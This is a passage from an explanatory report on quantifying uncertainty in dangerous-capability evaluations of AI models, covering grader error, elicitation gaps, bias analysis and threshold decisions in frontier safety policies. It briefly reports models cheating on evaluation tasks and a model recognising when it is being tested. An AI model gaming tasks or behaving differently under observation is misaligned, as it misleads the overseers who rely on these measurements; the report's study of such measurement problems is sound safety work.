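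### Lower bounds and safety margins

Critics argue that capability evaluations may greatly underestimate a model, since unknown prompts or scaffolds could bring out more capability. Bowen and colleagues agree and say decision-makers should treat the results as lower bounds and keep conservative safety margins. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also want thresholds to include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

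Reading a score as a lower bound works well when the score is high. If a model clearly exceeds the threshold in one set-up that the actor could use, better elicitation can't bring it back below. A low score read this way doesn't rule out a dangerous capability, since "at least 30%" is also compatible with a true success rate of 90%, so all the reassurance has to come from the safety margin. If the invented developer strengthens its safeguards at a score of 30% instead of 40%, it is assuming that the elicitation gap is at most 10 points. If each doubling of tokens adds 3 points, as in the example, a tenfold increase would use up the whole margin.

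No single margin suits every test either. A ten-point margin would have been far more than enough for the larger budgets on SWE-Bench Pro but smaller than the average gain on FrontierMath. With a margin wide enough for the worst case, many harmless models would be put under burdensome safeguards.

Google DeepMind noted in 2025 that elicitation can always be improved further. "Full" elicitation is therefore never reached, and an evaluator can never be certain that a margin is large enough.

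The natural response is to fix the actor's resources, so that the evaluator only has to find the best result an actor could get with a stated budget, level of access and amount of time, rather than the best anyone could ever get. For tokens, this gives a workable stopping point. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks this cost first falls as the budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker with many possible targets would choose a budget near the point where the cost per success is lowest, while one who badly wants a single target would keep spending past it.

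Matching an attacker's resources helps an evaluator less with ideas than with tokens, because a clever prompt or scaffold may take almost no resources to develop. Suppose one team in a hundred would find a scaffold that adds 15 points. An evaluator with one team has a 1% chance of finding it. If 200 teams of attackers search, there is an 87% chance that at least one finds it, even if none has more resources than the evaluator. The estimand therefore has to specify how many people will search and whether they share what they find.

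A capability estimate needs a date because the same sum of money buys more capability from an unchanged model as tokens become cheaper and public scaffolds improve. A developer that controls access to its model can repeat the test every few months and tighten its safeguards. Once the weights are published, the developer can't take them back, so before releasing them it needs to consider what actors will be able to do with them years later.

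Specifying the actor's resources helps least for automated AI research, because the relevant actor is often the developer itself. With its own researchers, private tools and huge computing budget, the developer can use almost any existing elicitation method, so an outside evaluator must again rely on what the company discloses.

Few companies have described the actor precisely. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' published safety policies on whether they justify why their elicitation methods are comprehensive enough to match realistic attackers. OpenAI received 90%. Anthropic and Microsoft each received 75%, but neither gave quantitative details. Five companies scored zero. The scores reflect only written commitments, so companies may do more in practice.

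METR instead treats benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what a system can do in the real world, because agents have usually done better on tidy software tasks than in messier settings. For example, agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when running a vending machine. AISI's simulated networks are also easier than many real ones, because no defenders respond to the attack.

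A score can be a lower bound on the success rate a system could reach on the test tasks and still exceed its success rate against a defended network. An evaluator can't assume that the two errors cancel. Better elicitation might add 12 points in one case and 1 point in another, and the evaluator has to measure the difference between a test and a real attack separately.

Where the shortfall comes from the token limit, the developer in the running example can replace much of the margin with a measurement. Running all 200 tasks once with a limit of 50 million tokens would cost about $2,000 at AISI's average cost. The margin would then only have to cover better scaffolds, further training and future improvements, for which no comparable curve exists.

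## Combining sampling error and structural error in one range

The developer in the running example now has three reasons to doubt the recorded 30%. The grader marks a quarter of true successes as failures, 20 runs are in dispute, and a better scaffold or a larger token budget might raise the success rate. Each of these alone could add 9 or 10 percentage points, and the interval of 24% to 36% accounts for none of them. Statisticians, epidemiologists and physicists have developed four ways to combine such errors with sampling error in one range, and the resulting ranges can look alike but mean different things.

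### Refitting under every reasonable set of choices

An analyst who can defend several ways of processing the data can try them all. Steegen et al. (2016) called this a multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. The analyst lists the reasonable options for every arbitrary choice, removes combinations whose options contradict each other, and repeats the analysis for each remaining combination.

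Steegen et al. tried this on two published studies of whether fertility affects women's religiosity and political views. They found five arbitrary choices, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating one man counts as single. These gave 120 combinations for the smaller study and 210 for the larger. The original analysis of the smaller study had found a significant effect on religiosity, but the effect was significant in only 7 of the 120 combinations. A grid of all the results showed that much of the disagreement in the larger study depended on one ambiguous answer about relationship status, which a clearer question would have removed.

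Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, start from a similar list but sort the results by size and plot them above a chart of the choices behind each one. They re-examined a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 reasonable analyses, the estimated effect ran from one death fewer to 12 more, and only 37 supported the claim with a significant result. They then shuffled the hurricanes' names many times and reran every analysis to see what the curve would look like if names had no effect. Shuffling is of little use for a capability estimate, because the developer already knows the model can do some of the tasks and wants to know how many.

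The developer has three choices to make. One is whether to apply the correction formula for the grader's known error rates. It applies only to the 180 unflagged runs, since a reviewer has already read the other 20. Of these 180, the grader passed 60, or 33.3%, which the formula turns into 42.9%. That is about 77 successes, or 38.6% of all 200 runs. (The earlier 38.4% came from correcting all 200 runs, with the flagged ones counted as ordinary failures.)

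The developer must also decide whether to score the flagged runs as failures, drop them or score them as passes, and whether to assume that an attacker could get more out of the model. The grid below shows results for no attacker gain and for a gain that raises the odds of success by half. For example, such a gain would change odds of 30 to 70 (a 30% success rate) to 45 to 70 (a 39.1% success rate).

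| Flagged runs | Grader uncorrected, no gain | Grader corrected, no gain | Grader uncorrected, odds up by half | Grader corrected, odds up by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 30.0% | 38.6% | 39.1% | 48.6% |
| Dropped | 33.3% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 53.0% |
| Passed | 40.0% | 48.6% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

The twelve estimates range from 30% to about 59%. Only two, 30.0% and 33.3%, fall inside the sampling interval of 24% to 36%, and eight are at or above the 40% threshold.

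Counting the flagged runs as passes instead of failures changes the estimate most, by an average of 10.2 percentage points over the grid. The elicitation gain adds 9.8 points and the grader correction 9.2, so no single choice dominates. The order also depends on how extreme the options are. Failing all 20 flagged runs and passing all 20 are the identification bounds, so that choice can't have a larger effect. An elicitation gain that doubled the odds of success, however, would raise a 30% estimate to 46% and have the largest effect of the three.

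The span of 30% to 59% runs from the lowest to the highest estimate on the list. It is not a 95% interval, and no probability follows from it. Eight of the twelve estimates are at or above the threshold, but that share depends on what the developer put on the list, so it does not mean the model has a two-in-three chance of being over the threshold. Without the elicitation choice, three of six estimates would reach the threshold. With doubled odds as a third elicitation option, 14 of 18 would. Simonsohn and colleagues ask analysts to leave out redundant options, but no rule determines how many scenarios to include for a concern about elicitation.

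The span also leaves out sampling error. To include it, the developer can compute a 95% interval for each of the twelve estimates and report the range from the lowest endpoint to the highest, here about 24% to 67% if the grader's error rates are known exactly. This range has at least 95% coverage if one of the twelve combinations is right, because it contains that combination's interval, but that coverage isn't guaranteed if none of them is right.

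Barry's refits of METR's time-horizon curve were a small multiverse analysis, but they mostly changed one choice at a time. Zhang and colleagues show why that can mislead. Their benchmark had a faulty scorer and a scaffold that did much of the models' work. The scorer checked the form of the answer without comparing it to the true records, so an invented set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set. All seven models still tied when Zhang and colleagues replaced only the scorer, and the old scorer hid much of the difference between good and bad submissions when they replaced only the scaffold. The real differences appeared only after they fixed both. An evaluator who tested one change at a time could have concluded that neither fault mattered much.

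### Drawing the unknown inputs from distributions

Probabilistic bias analysis gives each unknown input a distribution. A grid lists a gain of zero and a gain of half without weighting them by plausibility, and it omits the values in between. Epidemiologists use probabilistic bias analysis for studies in which they can't randomise who is exposed to a risk. Greenland (2005) argues in *Multiple‐bias modelling for analysis of observational data* that conventional results reflect only random error, so readers must judge the other errors informally. When standard errors are small, he writes, such judgments often fail to capture the remaining uncertainty and how its sources interact.

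The analyst begins with a formula that connects the recorded result to the true one. For the running example it is

odds(θ) = k × odds( 0.9 × (p + Sp − 1)/J + 0.1 × h ),

where θ is the honest success rate that an attacker could achieve, p is the recorded pass rate of 33.3% in the unflagged runs, h is the share of the flagged runs in which the model would have succeeded honestly, and k is the factor by which better elicitation multiplies the odds. A computer draws a value for the sensitivity, the specificity, h and k from their distributions, adds a random draw for sampling error, and calculates θ. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the range.

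The developer has data for two of the inputs. From the 100 known successes and 100 known failures that people labelled earlier, it estimates a sensitivity near 0.75 and a specificity near 0.98, with a known spread. It has no data for h and k, so it has to choose a distribution for each. In the table, all values of h within its limits are equally likely, as are all values of the logarithm of k. The figures come from a normal approximation, which should be within about a point of a full simulation.

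| Honest success in flagged runs (h) | Factor on the odds (k) | Median | 95% range | Probability of 40% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 39% | 29% to 49% | 39% |
| 0 to 1/3 | 1 to 1.1 | 41% | 32% to 52% | 61% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 49% | 36% to 61% | 91% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 57% | 39% to 74% | 97% |

Every row uses the same 200 runs and 200 labels. Changing only the assumptions about h and k moves the probability that the model is at or over the threshold from 39% to 97%.

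Each range is a credible interval, like the one in the biology trial, so 95% confidence in it is justified only if the reader accepts the distributions in its row.

In the row with a median of 49%, sampling error accounts for about 45% of the variance, the flagged runs and elicitation for about 20% each, and the grader's error rates for 15%. The developer can use this breakdown to decide what to do next. An unlimited number of tasks would only narrow the range from 36%–61% to about 39%–58%. Rerunning the tasks with the flaw repaired, or testing with a larger token budget, would replace one of the guesses with data.

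The calculation assumes the inputs are independent, which they may not be. A more capable model might cheat less and also gain more from a larger budget, so h and k would be high together. If they always rose and fell together, the range would widen to about 34%–63%. The change is small here, but it could be large with more inputs that all push the estimate in the same direction.

### Type A and Type B uncertainty

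Physicists often need the same answer without a simulation. Their standard method comes from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which the International Organization for Standardization and other international bodies first published in 1993. The guide classifies uncertainties by how the analyst evaluates them. A Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated observations, and a Type B evaluation uses anything else, such as a manufacturer's specification, earlier experience or expert judgement.

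The analyst first corrects the result for every known systematic error, then expresses each remaining uncertainty as a standard deviation. If all that is known about an error is that it lies in a range of width w, the standard deviation is w/√12. The analyst combines the standard deviations as

u = √( u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + … ),

and usually reports the result plus or minus 2u, which corresponds to about 95% if the combined error is roughly normal.

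In the running example, correcting the grader gives 38.6%. Suppose the flagged runs could add 0 to 10 points, and raising the odds by up to half could add another 0 to about 10. Using the midpoint of each range adds about 10 points in total, for an estimate of about 49%.

| Source of uncertainty | Evaluation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks and attempts | Type A, from the 200 runs | 4.3 points |
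| The grader's error rates | Type A, from 200 labelled runs | 2.5 points |
| Honest success in the flagged runs | Type B, 0 to 10 points | 2.9 points |
| Gain from better elicitation | Type B, 0 to 10 points | 2.9 points |
| Combined | | 6.5 points |

The range is 49% plus or minus 13 points, or 36% to 62%. This nearly matches the bias analysis because both use the same assumptions and the formula is nearly linear over this range. The shortcut would work less well for a success rate near zero or a time horizon with a long upper tail, because a symmetric range fits these poorly.

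Like the range from a bias analysis, the guide's combined range is a statement of reasonable belief, since two of the four standard deviations came from judgement. Its main advantage is that a reader who disagrees with a line in the table can change it and redo the sum on paper.

The correction is the step evaluators are most likely to skip. An elicitation gap can only raise this estimand, so widening the interval evenly around 30% would put half of the extra width on the lower side, where an elicitation gap could not move the true rate.

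### Averaging over models

Bayesian model averaging gives each rival model a weight, its probability of being right, and mixes their results. The statistician David Draper made the case for it in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995), where he argued that analysts who pick one model and then ignore the choice are too confident. For models M₁, M₂ and so on,

P(θ | data) = Σ P(Mⱼ | data) × P(θ | data, Mⱼ).

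The variance of the mixture is the average variance within the models plus the variance between the models' estimates. An ordinary confidence interval reflects only the variance within one model.

Suppose the developer corrects the grader, assumes no elicitation gain, and treats failing, dropping and passing the flagged runs as three models. These models give estimates of 38.6%, 42.9% and 48.6%. With equal weights, the 95% range of the mixture is about 32% to 55%, and the probability of being at or over the threshold is 69%. If the developer gives 80% of the weight to failing the runs and 10% to each of the others, the range is about 30% to 52% and the probability is 47%.

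Running more tasks can't correct a poor choice of starting weights for the three treatments of the flagged runs. Ordinarily, a model that predicts the data better gains weight as results come in, but these treatments predict exactly the same recorded results, so the final weights are the ones the developer started with. For METR's curves, the data give some information about which one fits, but Barry's comparison found little difference between several of them.

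Model averaging is therefore better suited to disputes about the shape of a curve than to disputes about cheating. If the weights come only from judgement, the method is a bias analysis with three possible values of h, and the single number it produces looks more objective than it is.

### What polls and physical constants suggest about widening

All four methods depend on someone listing the errors. Another approach is to check how wrong stated errors have been in fields where the truth later became known.

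Election polls provide the best record for comparing stated margins of error with actual errors. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) compared 4,221 late polls for 608 US state-level elections with the results. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the stated margins of error implied. Polls of the same election shared errors that averaged about 2 points, which explains part of the excess.

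Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff did the same for physics in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986). They found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 ± 4 km/s. The accepted value is now 299,792 km/s, so he was off by four times his stated uncertainty. Physicists then commonly reported a "probable error", a range that should contain the true value half the time. If the 4 km/s was a probable error, he was still off by nearly three standard deviations.

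A developer could apply the polling ratio and double the interval's width, giving a range of 17% to 43%. The wider range reaches the threshold, but there are good reasons not to trust it.

The ratio of real error to stated error isn't always two, even for polls. If sampling explains 1.75 points of a typical error of 3.5, the other errors contribute about 3 points, since the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total. A poll with four times as many respondents would have half the sampling error and the same other errors, so its real error would be 3.6 times the stated one. The 3 points might carry over to another poll, unlike the ratio, but nothing suggests that they also apply to a cyber evaluation.

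Doubling the margin of error also leaves the estimate unchanged. In the example with a median of 49%, the combined standard deviation of 6.5 points happens to be about twice the original standard error of 3.2. But anyone who kept 30% as the estimate would expect to be off by about 20 points, or roughly six times that standard error, because most of the error is in one direction. Polls err in both directions, so a wider symmetric margin suits them better.

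Pollsters can also check their estimates against an election result within weeks. The closest equivalent for capability evaluations is a later test of the same system with better methods, and evaluators haven't collected enough of these to calculate their own ratio.

The records do support the weaker conclusion that an evaluator who estimates almost no structural error has probably left some out, since stated errors were too small in two fields with far more practice at measurement than AI evaluation has. Polls also shared errors with one another, so similar scores from three institutes that use the same task suite and the same grader should not be counted as three independent confirmations.

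### Multiplying validity rates across the pipeline

A proposal from August 2026 offers a much simpler calculation. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, divides an evaluation into three layers and gives each a validity between 0 and 1. V₁ describes how well the tasks represent the intended ability, V₂ how closely simulated users or environments match real ones, and V₃ how well the grader agrees with an independent reference. The validity of the whole evaluation is then at most

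V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

If the layers lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, the product is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.42. Caban proposes independently validating any evaluation with a product of 0.50 or less before basing an important deployment decision on it, and redesigning any evaluation with a product of 0.30 or less.

The basic warning is sound, since three modest faults can add up to a serious one. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark fits this warning well, because improving one layer can't help when another carries no information about the model. But Caban describes the formula as a conceptual model, not a proved theorem, and it assumes that the layers fail independently.

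Without independence, the product is not an upper limit. It is easiest to interpret if each validity is the share of tasks on which that layer works properly. The share of tasks that are sound in all three layers is then 70% if the faults overlap as much as possible, well above the supposed maximum of 42%, and 25% if they never overlap. Caban expects dependence to make matters worse, for instance when models from one company write the tasks, simulate the users and grade the answers. That is plausible for shared biases, but a badly written task can easily break both the simulation and the grading, so that their faults overlap.

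Errors that push scores in opposite directions are a bigger problem, because a validity value doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. In Caban's calculations, the τ-bench airline tasks get a V₁ of 0.62 because an agent giving empty replies could score 38%, and OSWorld gets 0.72 because of its outdated checks. Credit for empty replies raises scores and outdated checks lower them, but the formula counts both as losses of validity.

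In the running example, suppose the model would have failed every flagged run without cheating, and the developer counts them all as passes and doesn't correct the grader. Counting those runs as passes adds 10 points, and the grader's errors subtract 8.6. The score is 40.0% and the true rate is 38.6%, so the two large errors mostly cancel, leaving an error of 1.4 points. Multiplying the two validities would make the measurement look very poor. Several small errors in the same direction can also move a score across a threshold even though every layer has a high validity.

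The product also doesn't convert into percentage points. A validity of 0.42 doesn't determine whether a score of 30% should be 25% or 60%, so it can't provide the ends of a range.

Caban could not calculate the product for any of the benchmarks in the paper. Most of them grade with fixed test code, which gives the same result every time, so there is no agreement between graders for V₃ to measure. A consistent rule can still be wrong, as when a check for the word "Paris" accepts an answer saying that Paris is not the capital of France. Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, chosen to cover different kinds of failure, may be more useful. In 26 of them, the researchers reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Anyone who wanted to run a bias analysis on those results would have little information about the grader's error rates.

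### Objections to a combined range

In a bias analysis, the developer invents the distributions for h and k, and the table shows how much this matters. The ordinary interval is no more objective, because it also depends on assumptions but doesn't state them. The formula gives the ordinary interval when the grader is perfect, h is fixed at 0 and k is fixed at 1, and hardly anyone who read the logs would defend all three assumptions. Short et al. (2026), in a guide to multiverse analysis, note that researchers can often defend such choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

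The complaint still applies to reporting a single row. "A 91% probability of being over the threshold" sounds like a measurement, but a developer with an interest in the outcome could have chosen the row with 39%. Showing several rows makes it harder to select a convenient answer. It also shows which conclusions depend on the assumptions. In this example, the probability varies widely between rows, but even the most favourable row has an upper end of 49%. No row supports the claim that the model is safely below 40%, which is what the original interval seemed to show.

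Scenario lists also leave out errors that nobody has thought of, and the objection is largely right on this point. In Draper's own example, a group of experts forecast oil prices in the early 1980s using ten economic models and a dozen scenarios. By 1986 the price had fallen far below what the models predicted. Averaging over the models would have widened the forecast, but not enough to include a collapse that none of them allowed for.

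An evaluator can add a line for unknown errors to the Type B table. A standard deviation of 5 points would raise the combined figure from 6.5 to 8.2 and widen the range to about 32%–65%. Nothing in the developer's data supports 5 points rather than 2 or 10, so the line should stay separate, where readers can see how much it widens the range. The polling and physics records are a reason not to set it to zero.

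The opposite danger is counting the same error twice. Suppose the developer drops 50 of the 200 tasks because their solutions are public, and the score changes. Dropping 50 tasks at random would typically move a 30% score by about 1.9 points, and the sampling interval already covers that variation. If the developer treats a 2-point change as a new structural error and combines it with the standard error of 3.2 points, the range becomes about 18% wider for no reason. Only a change well beyond what random removal would produce is evidence that the public tasks differ from the rest.

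The same applies to differences between scaffolds, graders or prompts. If five scaffolds on separate sets of 200 tasks have scores with a standard deviation of 4 points, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Subtracting the squares and taking the square root leaves a real standard deviation between scaffolds of about 2.3 points, which is the figure to combine with the sampling error.

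## Reporting the uncertainty to those who decide

The developer in the running example has to decide whether its model needs stronger safeguards before release, and its policy requires them if the success rate reaches 40%. The sampling interval, 24% to 36%, lies below that threshold. One of the combined ranges, which also allows for grader errors, the flagged runs and weak elicitation, is 36% to 61% and includes the threshold. The decision can depend on which range the decision-makers see and on the rule they use to compare a range with a threshold.

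### What a mistake costs in each direction

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to identify the decision a test will inform before they design it. If an evaluation misses a dangerous capability, the resulting decision may carry serious risks. An evaluation that is too strict restricts useful models, and people may no longer trust it when a real danger appears.

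Let P be the probability that the true success rate is at or above the threshold. M is the cost of a miss, which means releasing a dangerous model with too few safeguards, and F is the cost of a false alarm. Keeping the current safeguards has an expected cost of P × M, and strengthening them has an expected cost of (1 − P) × F. Strengthening is the cheaper choice on average when

P > F / (F + M).

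Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost the developer $20 million in delays and security work, and a miss would cause $400 million of harm on average. The break-even probability is then 20/420, or about 5%. The table applies these costs to some of the probabilities from the earlier bias analysis.

| What the estimate allows for | Probability of 40% or more | Expected cost of keeping current safeguards | Expected cost of strengthening them |
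|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 0.1% | $0.4 million | $20 million |
| Also the grader's errors | 39% | $156 million | $12 million |
| Also the flagged runs, and a gain in the odds of up to half | 91% | $364 million | $2 million |
| The same, with a gain of up to threefold | 97% | $388 million | $0.6 million |

A developer who considers only sampling error would keep the current safeguards. Using any of the other three rows, the developer would strengthen them, although the probabilities in those rows range from 39% to 97%. The dispute over the flagged runs and elicitation would affect the decision only if a false alarm were at least about two thirds as bad as a miss.

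Nobody can estimate the harm from a cyber catastrophe with much accuracy, but the decision depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and any rule for comparing a range with a threshold implies such a ratio. Suppose a developer strengthens its safeguards unless the upper end of a 95% range is below the threshold. It then tolerates a 2.5% chance of a miss, which makes sense if a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. Comparing the median with the threshold treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Waiting until the lower end passes the threshold makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a miss.

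The developer can also run more tests before it decides. In the 39% row, strengthening the safeguards has an expected cost of about $12 million, so perfect information could save at most that much. Rerunning the tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens would cost about $2,000, which is worthwhile if it has even a small chance of changing the decision and doesn't delay it for long.

Expected harm probably rises gradually with the success rate, but this calculation treats a model at 39% as harmless and one at 41% as dangerous. Decision-makers need the whole range as well as the probability, because a model that is probably just over the threshold is less worrying than one that could be 20 points over.

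### A range on both sides of a threshold

Anthropic faced a similar decision in November 2026. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company will cross its threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years' worth of progress into one. Before then, it plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached this point, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

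After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times as fast. If this is a 95% interval and is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 50% chance that the speed-up was at least twofold. Anthropic should act as if it has crossed the twofold threshold under the rule based on the upper end of the interval, but it is well below the threshold under the rule based on the lower end.

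The answer also depends on whether the threshold refers to the whole speed-up or only the part due to AI. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Counting only that part lowers the estimate from 2 to about 1.8 and the chance of being over the threshold to about 27%. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read both the report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and also shows that the choice of data matters, since including Anthropic's recent internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

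Outsiders can't check most of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which co-founder Sam McCandlish called proprietary. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. A range of 1.3 to 3 is much less useful to a regulator who can't see which assumptions produced it.

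### What the published wording means for a decision

Reports most often give a single estimate with an interval, but readers may notice only the estimate. Lee points out that viewers of METR's chart have to hover over the dot for Claude Opus 4.6 to see its interval of 5 to 66 hours. He thinks the 12-hour estimate contributed heavily to the impression that AI progress was accelerating. METR's David Rein responded on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

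When a model is near the limit of what a test can measure, METR sometimes reports a floor. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it reported "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder.

A reader could easily mistake this 16-hour floor for a statistical lower bound, but it is the point beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable. The lower end of the interval is only about half as high. If the interval is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, a one-sided 95% lower bound would be about 10 hours. So if a policy set a threshold at 12 hours, readers could take "at least 16 hours" to mean that the model had crossed it, even though the interval extends below 12 hours.

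Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, considered the online alarm over the Mythos Preview estimate unjustified. He argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a graph based on it shows nothing about reliability. This objection is strong if the question is whether a company could let the model work unsupervised, but weaker for a cyber attack, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

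Decision-makers can't yet get an estimate of the time horizon at 99% reliability. METR explains that measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Evaluators can also report a range without a single estimate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* does this for tasks that the model has to solve without writing out its reasoning. Because GPT-6 Astra solved nearly the whole test suite, the paper gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. This makes it harder for readers to quote a falsely precise number, while still showing them which values the evaluators consider most likely.

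If the main uncertainty is about the scoring rule, a single range may not show why it is wide. METR therefore gave separate results for GPT-5.6 Sol under different rules for handling cheating, and declined to call any of them robust. Separate results let a decision-maker choose the rule that fits the threshold.

An evaluator can also choose not to publish an estimate. METR publishes a time horizon for a public model only when it is confident in the estimate, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In early September 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the models without a published estimate. A missing estimate can have several causes, including METR's limited staff. But the strongest models are often the hardest to measure, so decision-makers shouldn't take a missing estimate as reassurance.

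People often misinterpreted METR's original chart because its measures are complex, according to MIT Technology Review, as cited by Newsroom America. METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes a section on robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks. Such plots can show a technical reader whether the fitted curve is believable, but a board or a minister will still need someone to explain what a bad fit means for the decision.

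### How developers judge ambiguous scores

Developers usually report these results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. The intervals in it may account for even less uncertainty than a full sampling interval does. In the January 2025 system card for o3-mini, OpenAI calculated 95% intervals by resampling the model's attempts while keeping the problems fixed. It warned that this method can underestimate the uncertainty for very small datasets. Such intervals apply only to benchmark accuracy.

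The decision about a threshold is often a separate judgement from the capability estimate. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its policy. Reuters reported at the time that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI classified the model as Critical.

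"Cannot rule out" is a useful trigger for precautions because the developer can act before it has proof. But it is a vague description of the evidence, because it can be true whether the probability is 3% or 90%, and it is true of any model that nobody has tested. In the running example, the developer could not rule out 40% under any of the assumptions in the bias analysis. Decision-makers would learn more from a probability, even a rough one, and a description of the tests that did not settle the question.

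Anthropic took a similar precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards. It had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. Google DeepMind builds in a safety margin by setting an "alert threshold" below each critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level. This margin protects only against errors smaller than the gap between the two levels.

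In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not meet the self-improvement threshold. The statement quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives no probabilities for these decisions, so a reader can't tell from it whether Sol narrowly missed the threshold or was far below it. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which could cause errors that no sampling interval reflects.

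### Legal duties and voluntary standards

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose AI models pose systemic risks must, among other things, evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, a policy on how they manage the most serious risks. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

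The Code requires signatories to try to match what realistic attackers could get out of the model. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for uncertainties such as weak elicitation. The margin must be appropriate to the risk, which leaves its size largely to each signatory.

California's SB-53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This weakens the law as a check on how companies handle uncertain scores. A violation is much easier to establish when a company has promised stronger safeguards whenever the upper end of a stated range reaches 40% than when it has promised "appropriate" measures against "severe" risks.

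Most frameworks are closer to the second kind. On a scale where 100% represents the standards of established high-risk industries, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies between 8% and 34%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and several measure risk relative to competitors. The scores don't measure whether the companies followed their policies, but outsiders can hardly check compliance with a policy that makes no specific commitments.

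The other main standards are voluntary. NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, was open for comment until 31 March 2026, according to NIST. No final version seems to have followed. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes several practices for evaluators that bear on structural error: looking for bugs in their tests, sharing detailed results and qualifying their claims. The draft also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format, which can cause random or systematic variation.

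The draft's statistical guidance draws on an existing NIST guide to measurement uncertainty, so an evaluator could use it to justify a combined range. But an evaluator could also respond to the warning by adding one sentence of caveats without changing the interval.

The Princeton researchers want the final guide to treat reliability as a separate goal from accuracy. They point out that a system with 90% accuracy may be suitable for assisting a person but not for working alone. They also found that grading errors distort estimates of how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy, because a system that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, these estimates improved for almost every system.

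A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results, which is what decision-makers most need help with. It also excludes agent evaluations, which cyber thresholds often depend on, although many of its practices apply to them.

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests related to chemical and biological weapons. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as setting out what companies should share to demonstrate the rigour of their evaluations. It says developers should report how they checked an automated grader, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how uncertain the scores are, which are the three main concerns here. These details would give outsiders much of what they need to do their own bias analysis.

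*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a format that combines existing records about models, benchmarks and test runs. The cards flag missing settings, record whether the developer or an outsider reported a score, and show where reported scores disagree. Evaluators don't have to fill in every field, because Reuel and colleagues wanted to avoid the burden that has limited the use of earlier checklists. A developer can therefore leave out the grader's error rates and still have a valid card.

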